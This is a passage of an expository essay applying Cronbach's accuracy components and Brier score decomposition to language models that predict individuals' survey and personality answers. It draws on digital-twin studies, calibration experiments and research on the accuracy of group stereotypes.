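The 0.74 is less impressive than it looks, because the size of a stereotype correlation depends a good deal on whether the questionnaire includes an item with an obviously unusual answer. Seven of the eight questions had average answers between 1.57 and 2.05. The other asked how far the candidate had felt like the person being interviewed rather than the interviewer, and it averaged 3.09, toward the "not at all" end. A judge who knew only that this question would have a higher average, and predicted the same average for all the others, would have had a stereotype correlation of 0.92.

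Candidate 8 had a stereotype correlation of 0.92, but he expected the items to differ far more than they did. His predicted averages had a spread of 0.76, while the true spread was 0.44. By the formula above, his error was about 0.16 per item. It would have been 0.19 if he had expected all the items to have the same average, and 0.03 if he had kept his correlation and used the true spread.

Cronbach also estimated how consistent the candidates' scores would be with a different set of questions, where 1 means perfectly consistent and 0 means not at all. The estimate was only 0.14 for overall accuracy but 0.73 for differential accuracy. The consistency in differential accuracy seemed to come mostly from a habit of exaggerating or playing down differences between people, rather than from a stable skill at reading individuals. The spread of a candidate's predictions had a consistency of 0.79,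 while the differential correlation had a consistency of only 0.18. Some candidates always predicted large differences, and because they were poor at telling who differed from whom, they were consistently inaccurate.

Stone and Leavitt had found something similar in a study of people predicting children's answers. A judge's accuracy for one child was barely related to their accuracy for another, with consistencies from about zero to 0.30. Accuracy scores on two halves of the test for the same child agreed much better, with a median of 0.63. Stone and Leavitt attributed this partly to judges having a favorable attitude toward that child throughout.

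The Cornell data cover only eight judges and eight questions, so they can illustrate the method but can't support general conclusions, as Cronbach warned. He also simplified the data by averaging each man's answers over all seven interviews, which removed any differences in how the man had felt with each partner. And he counted each man's description of himself as a perfectly accurate prediction, so one in every eight predictions was right by definition.

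The components also leave out how a judge thinks traits go together. Candidate 3, a poor predictor, expected the most open people to be the least at ease, whereas in the real answers openness and ease tended to go together. The assistant that assumed Ana must dread an audience because she fears failure made the same sort of mistake. Such a mistake would appear in the table as error about individuals, but the size of the error wouldn't reveal its cause. To find the cause, Cronbach proposed comparing the pattern of links between traits in a judge's predictions with the real pattern. He called the pattern in the predictions the judge's implicit theory of personality, and considered it one of the most promising things to study.

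### When elevation is only a habit

Model D's predictions are all 4/3 too high. It might overestimate how strongly people feel, or it might tend to give high numbers. Cronbach suspected that elevation often reflects how a judge reads the words on the scale, and advised researchers to measure it separately or remove it. Asking judges to rank items instead of rating them removes elevation, along with any error in spread.

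Elevation is more informative when all the items measure the same quality in the same direction. Cronbach's example was a questionnaire in which every item measures morale. A high average prediction then means that the judge expects high morale, and the elevation correlation shows whether the judge knows whose morale is highest. The language models that overrated Facebook users' neuroticism and underrated their conscientiousness made an elevation error on each trait. A general preference for high or low numbers wouldn't explain these errors, because they went in opposite directions.

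There is good reason to check language models for habits first. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. About half the items were reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates more neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates less. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, but someone who habitually picks high numbers will agree with both.

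Subtracting the average score on one kind of item from the average on the other separates the trait from the habit. Suppose a respondent on a scale from 1 to 5 averages 4 on the worry items and 4 on the reversed ones. Half the difference is 0, which puts the trait at the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 4, and the habit accounts for the one point above the midpoint. A respondent who averages 4 on the worry items and 2 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and shows no habit.

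The people who agreed more with the neuroticism items tended to agree less with the reversed ones (a correlation of −0.82), while the models that agreed more with the neuroticism items tended to agree more with the reversed ones too (+0.68). Across the five traits, Meyer and colleagues attributed 81–90% of the differences between models to habit, and 9–16% of the differences between people. The ten proprietary models, which they tested in April and May 2026, had a weaker habit than the open models but a stronger one than the average person.

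The models also lack a shared bias that a researcher could correct for in advance. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, which is common in human surveys. In English, the models leaned toward "no" instead. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong leanings in both directions, depending on the model. Meyer and colleagues also found that some models leaned toward "yes" and others toward "no", and argue that an eagerness to please is therefore an unlikely explanation.

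The models in Meyer and colleagues' study answered about themselves. A model predicting Ana's questionnaire answers may well show the same habit, but that needs testing. Ana may have a habit too. If she tends to agree with everything, a judge who knows this can score well on differential elevation without knowing anything about her views.

### What reversing an item does

Suppose a researcher rewords item 2 so that agreement becomes disagreement. Every true answer x on the 0-to-10 scale then becomes 10 − x, so a 4 becomes a 6.

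The effect on Model D depends on why it was wrong. If it tends to give high numbers whatever the wording, it will still predict the true answer plus 4/3, and its error will still be all elevation. If it overestimates how strongly people hold the views in these items, its predictions for item 2 will reverse with the wording. Its errors on that item will become −4/3, while those on the other items stay at 4/3. The average error will then fall to 4/9, and most of the total squared error will move from elevation to stereotype accuracy.

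If Model S keeps predicting the average, which is now 7, its errors on item 2 also change sign. Its row averages then become 0.67, 0.33 and −1, so differential elevation falls from 0.67 to 0.52 and differential accuracy rises by the same amount.

| | Elevation | Differential elevation | Stereotype accuracy | Differential accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S, original wording | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.78 |
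| Model S, item 2 reversed | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 1.26 | 1.78 |
| Model D, original wording | 1.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Model D, item 2 reversed, habit of high numbers | 1.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Model D, item 2 reversed, mistaken belief | 0.20 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 | 1.78 |

Reversing half the items lets a researcher tell whether a model has a habit or a mistaken belief. A habit adds the same amount to every error, while a mistaken belief raises errors on the original items and lowers them on the reversed ones. Half the sum of the two average errors gives the size of the habit's effect, and half the difference gives the size of the belief's.

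The changes in Model S's components are more worrying, because its knowledge hasn't changed. They come from changes in the people's overall levels. Ana averaged 4 and Ben 3 under the original wording, but after the change Ana averages 4.67 and Ben 5. If the items don't measure a common quality, a person's overall level depends on how the items happen to be worded, and it makes little sense to score a model on whether it can identify who has the higher level.

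Adding the components in pairs solves this problem. Elevation plus stereotype accuracy is the average squared error in predicting each item's typical answer, and differential elevation plus differential accuracy is the average squared error in predicting how people differ on each item. Reversing an item's wording changes only the signs of that item's errors, provided the predictions are reversed too, so both sums stay the same. For a mixed set of opinions, these sums are safer to interpret than the separate components.

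### Do researchers need the components?

Jussim argues in *Accuracy* that the components are optional, partly on the grounds that influential work did not use them. Examples are Funder's 1995 paper on the realistic accuracy model and Egon Brunswik's lens model, which describes how visible cues about a person relate both to the truth and to the judge's impression.

Models S and D provide a test of Jussim's other argument, that a plain correlation removes many distortions. If a researcher correlates each model's nine predictions with the nine true answers, Model D scores 1, but Model S scores 0.52, even though its predictions don't distinguish Ana from Ben. Within any single item, Model S's predictions have no correlation with the true answers. Correlating within items separates knowledge of individuals from knowledge of typical answers, which was the main purpose of Cronbach's analysis, so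 a researcher who does this doesn't need to calculate all four components.

Researchers can also use components within a lens-model analysis or one based on Funder's model, a point for which Jussim cites Kenny, West and colleagues (2006). For example, a researcher could ask which cues help an AI model identify the typical answer and which help it tell people apart.

Modern versions are simpler to use than Cronbach's original components, which have also been criticized as too complicated. The social accuracy model, described in Kenny's glossary, predicts a judge's impressions from both the truth about the person and the average truth about everyone. Kenny calls the weight on the truth distinctive accuracy and the weight on the average normative accuracy. If the researcher enters the true answers unadjusted, Model S gets a weight of 0 on the truth and 1 on the average. Model D gets 1 on the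 truth and 0 on the average, and its extra 4/3 appears as a constant. These weights measure something different from Cronbach's components. Model D, for example, has no error about typical answers, but its normative weight is 0 because the truth about each person already accounts for all the variation in its predictions.

Cronbach derived the components from algebra, so they are parts of an accuracy score, not steps in a judge's thinking. He warned that components can be mathematically distinct and still be correlated. If a model gets the typical answer right, the component is the same whether the model remembers survey results or reasons about what most people would say. Jussim reviews three systems for dividing up accuracy, by Cronbach, by Kenny, and by Judd and Park, which were designed for different questions.

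The low reliability of the correlations is a more practical problem, since we can learn little about the judge from a component that changes with every new set of items. Cronbach recommended measuring each component on two independent sets of items and people. That was a lot of work in 1954, when a person had to make every prediction. A language model can make thousands of predictions in an afternoon, so the main difficulty now is finding enough people to supply the true answers.

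## How much predictions should differ from person to person

Cronbach showed that only a perfect judge's predictions should vary as much as the true values do. IQ scores, for example, have a standard deviation of 16, but a teacher's estimates of her pupils' IQs should have a smaller one unless she judges perfectly. The worse a judge is at telling people apart, the closer together the predictions should be, and a judge who can't tell them apart at all should predict the average for everyone.

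### Deriving the best spread

Take a single quantity, such as IQ, and suppose that the judge's average prediction is correct. Let s be the true spread (the standard deviation of the real values), p the spread of the predictions, and r the correlation between the two. The mean squared error has the same form as Cronbach's formula for differential elevation:

error = p² + s² − 2rps

Adding and subtracting r²s² turns this into:

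error = (p − rs)² + s²(1 − r²)

The spread of the predictions affects only the first term, which is never negative and is zero when p = rs. The best spread is therefore the correlation times the true spread. The second term is the error that remains because the judge doesn't know enough about the individuals.

Cronbach discussed a judge whose correlation with the truth is 0.40. If that judge estimates IQs, the formula gives these errors:

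| Spread of the estimates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (the average for everyone) | 256 |
| 6.4 (the best spread) | 215 |
| 12.8 | 256 |
| 16 (the true spread) | 307 |

If the teacher's hunches vary as much as real IQs do, and her hunch about one pupil is 132, she should write down about 113. Her hunch is 32 points above the average of 100, and 0.40 times 32 is about 13.

Estimates do better than guessing the average for everyone only if their spread is less than 2rs, which is twice the best spread. Here r is the correlation between the estimates and the true values, and s is the spread of the true values. Estimates that vary as much as the true values therefore beat the average only if the correlation is above 0.5. For example, a teacher with some real insight into her pupils can do worse than a stranger who guesses the average, 100, for every pupil.

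Psychologists had noticed that people's estimates tend to vary less than the things they estimate, and considered this a source of error. Cronbach argued that the smaller variation can make judgments more accurate. Two of the job candidates at Cornell were equally good at telling which of the others gave higher answers overall, but the one who underestimated the differences between people had a smaller error than the one who overestimated them. Cronbach also cited a finding by Gage that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described the typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the individual.

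If the judge's predictions have the best spread, their squared error is lower than that of predicting the average for everyone by a share r², where r is the correlation between the predictions and the true values. A correlation of 0.20 therefore reduces the error by at most 4%. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites an average correlation of about 0.2 for the digital twins of Peng and colleagues. At that correlation, predictions that varied as much as real people do would have 60% more squared error than predicting the average for everyone.

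Using the rule requires knowing the judge's correlation. If the correlation is estimated at 0.40 but is really 0.20, the rule gives a spread of 6.4, twice the best one, and the predictions are no more accurate than predicting the average for everyone. An AI developer can avoid this by measuring the correlation on people whose answers are already known.

Perfect predictions vary as much as outcomes do, but an imperfect judge doesn't improve by matching that spread. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) can be read as advice to match it, because its formula splits squared error into penalties for the wrong average, the wrong spread, and imperfect correlation. However, the correlation penalty grows with the spread of the predictions. Reducing the spread of the teacher's predictions from 16 to 6.4 raises the spread penalty from 0 to 92 but lowers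 the correlation penalty from 307 to 123, so the sum of the two falls from 307 to 215.

Shrinking predictions toward the average also changes which people the judge gets most wrong. The best predictions in the table would give pupils with a true IQ of 132 an average estimate of 105. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four models that completed a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users, based on the users' posts. The models did better on people near the middle of a trait than on people at the extremes, where their predictions often stayed close to central values. That alone doesn't show that a model is poor, since the best possible predictions would follow the same pattern. Stronger evidence against the models is that giving them the users' posts did not consistently improve their predictions over giving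 them no text.

### Predicting one person and simulating many

Predictions with the best spread are unsuitable when a researcher wants a set of artificial people who together resemble a population. If IQs follow a bell curve, about 3% of pupils score above 130. Fewer than one in 500,000 of the teacher's best predictions would be that high, so a school that used those predictions to count its gifted pupils would conclude that it had none.

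To simulate the class, the researcher can add a random amount to each prediction, with a standard deviation of 14.7, the square root of the variance of 215 that the judge can't predict. The simulated scores then vary as much as real ones, but they are much worse as predictions of individual pupils. Their squared error is 430 instead of 215, and their correlation with the true scores is 0.16 instead of 0.40, even though the judge has the same information about the pupils. A low correlation in a simulation may therefore understate how well a model can predict individuals, and a realistic spread is no evidence that it can predict them at all.

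A simulation's answers also have to vary for the right reasons. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 artificial respondents, each from a profile of one European Social Survey participant's recorded attributes, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. Differences between profiles accounted for 19% of the variation in the participants' answers. The variation between profiles in the simulated answers equalled 62% of the participants' total variation for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

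By Cronbach's rule, the best predictions from a profile would vary only as much as the profile justifies, which here is about 19% of the human variance. The models exaggerated the differences between kinds of people and left out most of the differences between people of the same kind. Repeated runs with the same profile produced only 12% of the variation that real people show after accounting for their profiles.

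The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for a profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the typical answer correlated 0.44 with individuals' answers.

Other methods have improved simulations of populations but still don't predict individuals reliably. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that separate AI agents based on 2,414 real survey participants failed to reproduce the population's spread of answers. A method that starts from the whole distribution came closer with three families of models, but its results for individuals remained unreliable. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) used some real answers to remove the bias from population estimates. One person's answer remained difficult to predict, partly because the model can't distinguish between people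 with the same demographic profile and partly because a person's behavior varies from day to day.

### Beliefs stated as probabilities

An assistant might state a 60% chance that Ana would accept a good job abroad, instead of predicting her rating. A scoring rule turns such a forecast and the actual outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters can never expect a better score by stating something other than what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating anything else always gives a worse expected score.

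The best-known strictly proper rule, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they thought. The usual form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. Brier's own version also counted the error on the opposite outcome, which doubles the score for yes-or-no events.

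Suppose the assistant believes the chance is 60%. If it says so, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. If it claims to be certain, its expected score is 0.40, which is worse. Averaging the errors without squaring them would reward overconfidence, because the honest answer would score 0.48 and the claim of certainty would score 0.40.

A forecaster who can't tell one case from another should state the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens. This is often far from 50%. If 10% of users would accept the job, saying 10% each time scores 0.09, while saying 50% scores 0.25. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) describes an experiment in which people tended to answer 50% when they felt they knew little about an event. Their sense of how much they knew was only slightly related to their accuracy.

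### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, group the forecasts by the probability stated and find how often the event happened in each group.

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened. Despite the name, it measures error, so 0 is best.
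- Resolution is the average squared gap between how often the event happened in each group and how often it happened overall. Larger is better.
- Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends on the events and not on the forecaster.

Suppose an assistant forecasts whether each of 20 users would accept a job abroad. Ten have told it they love to travel. Six of those ten would accept, as would four of the other ten. The base rate is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.25. The table compares four ways of forecasting.

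| Assistant | Chance stated for travelers | Chance stated for others | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates the difference | 80% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Guesses too high | 80% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| States the true rates | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| States the base rate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The assistant that exaggerates scores worse than one that ignores travelers, even though it has learned something true about them. This is the same problem as in the IQ example. The outcomes have a spread of 0.5 and the forecasts correlate 0.20 with them, so the best spread for the forecasts is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.1, which gives forecasts of 60% and 40%. The assistant's forecasts have a spread of 0.3. Even with the best spread, its score would improve only from 0.25 to 0.24, the 4% that a correlation of 0.20 allows.

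Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the terms are also differences between Brier scores. Replacing each stated probability with the true rate for its group improves the exaggerating assistant's score from 0.28 to 0.24, and the difference, 0.04, is its reliability. Always predicting the base rate scores 0.25, so the assistant's resolution is 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. Every proper score splits into similar terms, according to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008).

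Comparing forecasters who face different cases requires accounting for how uncertain those cases are. Yates compares a diagnostician who scores 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have a disease with another who scores 0.23 on patients of whom 45% have it. Lower scores are better, and stating the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.09 in the first group and about 0.25 in the second. The second diagnostician therefore improved on the base rate, while the first did worse than it despite having the better raw score.

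Reliability combines an error in elevation with an error in dispersion. Yates derived a formula that links it to the average forecast, the spread of the forecasts and their relation to the outcomes. In simple cases like this one, it reduces to:

reliability = (average forecast − base rate)² + (spread of forecasts − best spread)²

Both assistants have a reliability figure of 0.04, or 0.2², because the exaggerating assistant's spread is 0.2 too large around the right average, while the other assistant has the right spread but an average that is 0.2 too high. With more than two forecast values, the figure includes a further term if the true rates don't rise in a straight line with the forecasts. A poor reliability figure therefore doesn't show whether a model should lower its probabilities or move them closer together.

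Resolution is closer to Cronbach's differential accuracy, because a model scores well on it only by separating cases that turn out differently. On a single question, it measures how well the model distinguishes people who will say yes from those who won't. That includes identifying people who tend to say yes to everything, which Cronbach would have counted as differential elevation. If a researcher pools many questions, resolution also rewards stereotype accuracy, as a pooled correlation does. To measure how well the model distinguishes individuals, the researcher again has to calculate resolution separately for each question.

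A good resolution score can also be misleading. Resolution ignores whether the higher forecasts went to the right people, so an assistant that swapped its forecasts for the travelers and the others would have the same resolution but worse reliability. Resolution also appears almost perfect if nearly every forecast is a different number, because each group of cases with the same forecast then usually contains only one case. Researchers usually sort forecasts into a few bands to avoid this.

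### Guessing which text a seventeen-year-old wrote

A model's stated confidence in a guess about someone is a forecast of the model's own accuracy. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested such forecasts with three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal and cautious answer, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets.

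In July 2026, Lee asked six models to match the texts to the three writers, each described by age and gender, and to rate their confidence in each match from 0 to 100. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the version that gave no information about where the texts came from, while the correlations pool four versions of the task.

| Model | Matches correct | Average stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
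|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but it was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so a user couldn't tell from its confidence which predictions to trust. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, but it was the only model that was significantly more confident when it was right, though the difference was small.

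DeepSeek V4's confidence barely varied, which is what Cronbach's rule recommends when the correlation is near zero, as it was here. Its mistake was being too confident overall. A model that was right 23% of the time and always said 88% would have a Brier score of 0.60. Always saying one third would lower that to 0.19. DeepSeek V4 also gave the most self-critical explanations after Lee revealed the answers, and 68 of the 114 used some form of the word "stereotype".

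The matching task made the models look more knowledgeable than they were. When Lee removed the list of writers and asked for an age, even Claude Fable 5 guessed the 17-year-old's age to within about three years only 26% of the time. In the matching task, telling Claude Fable 5 that the texts came from a community-college biology final cut its accuracy from 94% to 69%. Reminding GPT-5.6 Sol that writers adapt their style to their audience raised its matching accuracy from 63% to 84%.

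Three texts on one topic in one language can't establish how well any model judges age. Claude Fable 5's 94% comes from 36 attempts at the same puzzle, 33 of them completely correct, rather than from 36 sets of writers. Lee also chose the texts because their style was misleading. If formal writing usually comes from older people, a model that relies on that cue could do well with most writers and fail here, and its high confidence might be reasonable across a broader sample. Testing calibration would require texts typical of what a model normally sees, and having people do the same task would show how hard it is.

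### When to treat a user as typical

Cronbach applied his rule to teaching. Trainee teachers often learned that every pupil has a unique pattern of readiness and that teaching should fit the pupil rather than the statistical average. He quoted this principle from his own textbook, published the same year, and argued that it needed qualifying. A teacher can judge quite accurately how much arithmetic each pupil has learned, so she can usefully set different work. But if she can't judge creative potential in art, treating pupils differently based on her guesses would be a serious mistake, and she should use a method carefully chosen for the typical pupil.

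By the same reasoning, an assistant can adapt to one fact about a user while treating the user as typical in other ways. Ana's fear of failure in career decisions is good evidence that she worries about choosing the wrong career. It's much weaker evidence about speeches, so the assistant should have kept its prediction about speeches close to the average of 3 instead of lowering it to 1.

A person's earlier answers to similar questions often justify tailoring predictions to that person more closely than a general description, such as a persona, would. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), digital twins that used people's past ratings of messages made more varied and more accurate predictions than the other models tested. The extra variation helped because the past ratings supported it. By contrast, *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites several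 studies in which personas explained little of the variation between individuals.

In his argument, Cronbach assumes that the harm from a wrong guess grows with the square of the error and is the same in both directions, which isn't true of many decisions. If there is a 5% chance that a user has a nut allergy, the best single prediction is that the user doesn't have one. But an assistant suggesting recipes needs the probability as well as that prediction, because even a small chance of serious harm can justify a different response.

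An assistant that lacks good evidence about a user can often ask the user. When Peters, Cerf and Matz had a chatbot draw out people's personalities instead of just assisting them, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's questionnaire scores rose from 0.12 to 0.44. With the best spread of predictions, squared error would then fall by about 19% instead of 1%. One relevant question can therefore be more useful than an elaborate inference from a few remarks, provided the answer matters enough to justify the interruption and the user is willing to give it.

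## Do language models know individuals or only groups?

An assistant that knows only that Ana is a student can often predict her answers better than one that knows nothing about her, because students differ from other people on many questions. But it would make the same predictions for every other student, including those who disagree with her. To find out whether a model knows individuals, a researcher has to separate its errors about groups from its errors about the people within them.

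### Splitting the error

In Cronbach's method, differential accuracy is the average of r². Here r is what remains of each error after subtracting the model's overall error, its error about the person's general level and its error about the item's typical answer. To split this further, take one item and one group, and let b be the average of r over the group's members. Let w be what remains of one member's r after subtracting b. Then:

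r = b + w

average of r² = average of b² + average of w²

The product 2bw averages to zero because the values of w within each group add up to zero. The b² term is large when the model is wrong about how groups differ, and the w² term is large when it is wrong about how members of the same group differ.

Many researchers analyze one question at a time. A single question has no separate general level to remove, so the same split applies to the whole error about how people differ. Suppose four people rate from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to move abroad for a good job. Ana and Dev are students, and Eva and Finn are parents.

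| | Ana | Dev | Eva | Finn | Error between groups | Error within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Average for everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Group averages | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exaggerated group difference | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Differences within groups only | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model that knows only whether each person is a student can't do better than predict each group's average. If it doubles the real difference between the groups, its error rises to 2, the same as if it had ignored the groups.

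Exaggerating the difference between groups makes predictions worse regardless of what other information the model has. Giving everyone in a group the same prediction is a mistake only if the model has information that distinguishes them. A model given Ana's and Dev's answers to 500 other questions probably has enough information to distinguish the two.

### Three ways to be wrong about a group

In 1993 the psychologists Charles Judd and Bernadette Park distinguished three ways in which a group stereotype can be inaccurate:

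- Stereotypic inaccuracy is over- or underestimating how well the group fits the group stereotype. Exaggerating the differences between groups is a mistake of this kind.
- Valence inaccuracy is seeing the group as better or worse than it is.
- Dispersion inaccuracy is over- or underestimating how much the group's members vary.

*Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism* (Judd, Park and colleagues, 1995) describes how to measure beliefs about groups. To measure how strongly a group is believed to fit its stereotype, a researcher asks what percentage of members have attributes that fit the stereotype and what percentage have attributes that contradict it, then subtracts the second from the first. If a model estimates that 80% of students are adventurous and 30% are cautious, the difference is 50 points. If the true figures are 60% and 50%, the true difference is 10 points, so the model exaggerates the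 stereotype by 40. To measure perceived dispersion, the researcher asks where the highest and lowest members of the group fall on a scale.

These questions can reveal beliefs that predictions about individuals don't show. A model that predicts 4 for both Ana and Dev may still correctly estimate that students' answers range from 1 to 7.

People make both kinds of mistake about groups they don't belong to. *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability* (Judd, Ryan and Park, 1991) compared people's estimates with self-ratings from random samples of each group. People overestimated how well other groups fit their stereotypes. They also underestimated the variation within other groups more than within their own.

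Not every group shows this tendency. Judd and colleagues asked African American and White American students about each other. The African American students saw the other group as more uniform than its members saw themselves, which matches earlier research, but the White students did not.

### How accurate are people's group stereotypes?

Psychologists disagree about how accurate group stereotypes are. Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018), in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, argue that many stereotypes are accurate, though not all, and that few effects in social psychology are as large or replicate as well. They call this "stereotype accuracy", meaning the accuracy of beliefs about groups, not Cronbach's component of the same name. They argue that psychologists declared stereotypes inaccurate for decades without checking, and date the first adequate test to 1978, more than 50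 years after the concept entered social science.

In their view, an adequate test measures what people believe about a group and compares those beliefs with a criterion such as census data. Without measuring the beliefs, researchers can't judge their accuracy from evidence that two groups do or don't differ.

Many textbooks present a different view, and Jussim and colleagues quote several of them. In one, Whitley and Kite write that stereotypes may contain some truth about groups, but warn that relying on them to judge individuals can cause serious errors. In another, Greenberg and colleagues write that people exaggerate whatever differences exist and apply them to every member of the group.

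These positions are less opposed than they look. Researchers often measure accuracy with a correlation, and someone who doubles every real difference between groups still gets a perfect correlation. Americans, for example, are usually right about the direction of the differences between the two main political parties but exaggerate their size. Accuracy also depends on the subject. Beliefs about national personalities have mostly matched personality test results poorly.

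A correct belief about a group can also leave most of the differences between individuals unexplained. In the example, knowing the exact group averages removes only half of the error. Martin (2016), in *Are Stereotypes Accurate?*, accepts that it can be rational to apply a group stereotype that is generally true, but notes that most people can remember someone applying one to them that was false and unfair. People may also object on moral grounds to using a statistically valid generalization about race or sex, and evidence that it improves predictions doesn't answer that objection.

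### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Peng and colleagues tested whether language models capture more about people than their demographics. They invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, and had each person's digital twin answer the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The 1,784 participants each took part in seven or eight studies on average.

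The main results come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The accuracy score is based on the average size of the error, and 1 is perfect. Each correlation compares twins with people across participants on a single outcome.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy score | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No profile | 0.734 | 0.080 |
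| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding the rest of the profile to the demographic facts raised the accuracy score by 0.002, which could easily be chance. The correlation rose more clearly, from 0.145 to 0.197. The twins therefore captured a little about individuals that demographics don't reveal.

With no profile, the correlation should be zero, because the model has no information about the participant. It was 0.080 because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers changed with the version. Unless everyone sees the same version, knowledge of the questions can raise even a correlation across people.

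Newer models did no better. Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 produced the highest correlation, 0.232, with its randomness set to the minimum.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Peng and colleagues interpret this as bias in which people the model represents well. That may be right for education and income, but even an unbiased model would be more accurate for political moderates, because predictions near the average fit them best.

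### How correlation can rise while accuracy barely moves

In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics predict 3 for both, so each is off by 1. Twins based on full profiles predict 3 and 5, so each is also off by 1. Both sets of twins get the same accuracy score, although only the full-profile twins put the two people in the right order and the right distance apart. The full-profile twins' error is all elevation, and subtracting 1 from each prediction would remove it.

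Something similar happened with a real outcome, also about lack of control. Using full profiles instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but the accuracy score only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues describe the accuracy as virtually unchanged, but a useful improvement can look negligible when a score is already close to 1. Here the average error fell by 14%, from 0.108 of the scale to 0.093.

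Across all the outcomes, the twins' information about individuals could also improve accuracy only a little. Even with the best spread of predictions, a correlation of 0.145 removes 2.1% of the squared error that comes from differences between people, and a correlation of 0.197 removes 3.9%. The twins' average answers differed from people's average answers by 0.352 standard deviations, which adds about 12% to the squared error. Correcting the averages would therefore have improved accuracy more than making the best possible use of the information about individuals.

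### Correlating across questions

The digital twins that Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews correlated much more strongly with their human counterparts. But Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each person, while they calculated their own across people for each question.

Stereotype accuracy in Cronbach's sense raises a correlation across questions, which is why the average answers alone correlated 0.57 with Ana's in the first example.

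Researchers can solve this by subtracting each question's average from both the predictions and the answers before correlating them. The assistant's correlation with Ana's answers then falls from 0.88 to 0.65, and predicting the averages no longer produces any correlation, because every prediction becomes zero. When questions use scales of different lengths, a model also gets credit for predicting higher numbers on a 10-point scale than on a 4-point scale, unless the researcher first converts the answers to a common scale.

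*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a model can answer survey questions for a person without any information about them. Seven models answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious values, for 1,000 of its participants. They did so with no information about the participant, with a demographic profile, or after reading a conversation in which the participant supposedly asked for advice about a career or investments. GPT-5.1, the newest of the models, answered in March 2026.

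The first three columns of numbers are correlations across questions, averaged over participants. The last two give the share of participants for whom the model's answers were closer to their demographic group's typical answers than their own answers were. The researchers call this the homogenization rate.

| Model | No profile | Profile | Conversation | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversation |
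|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
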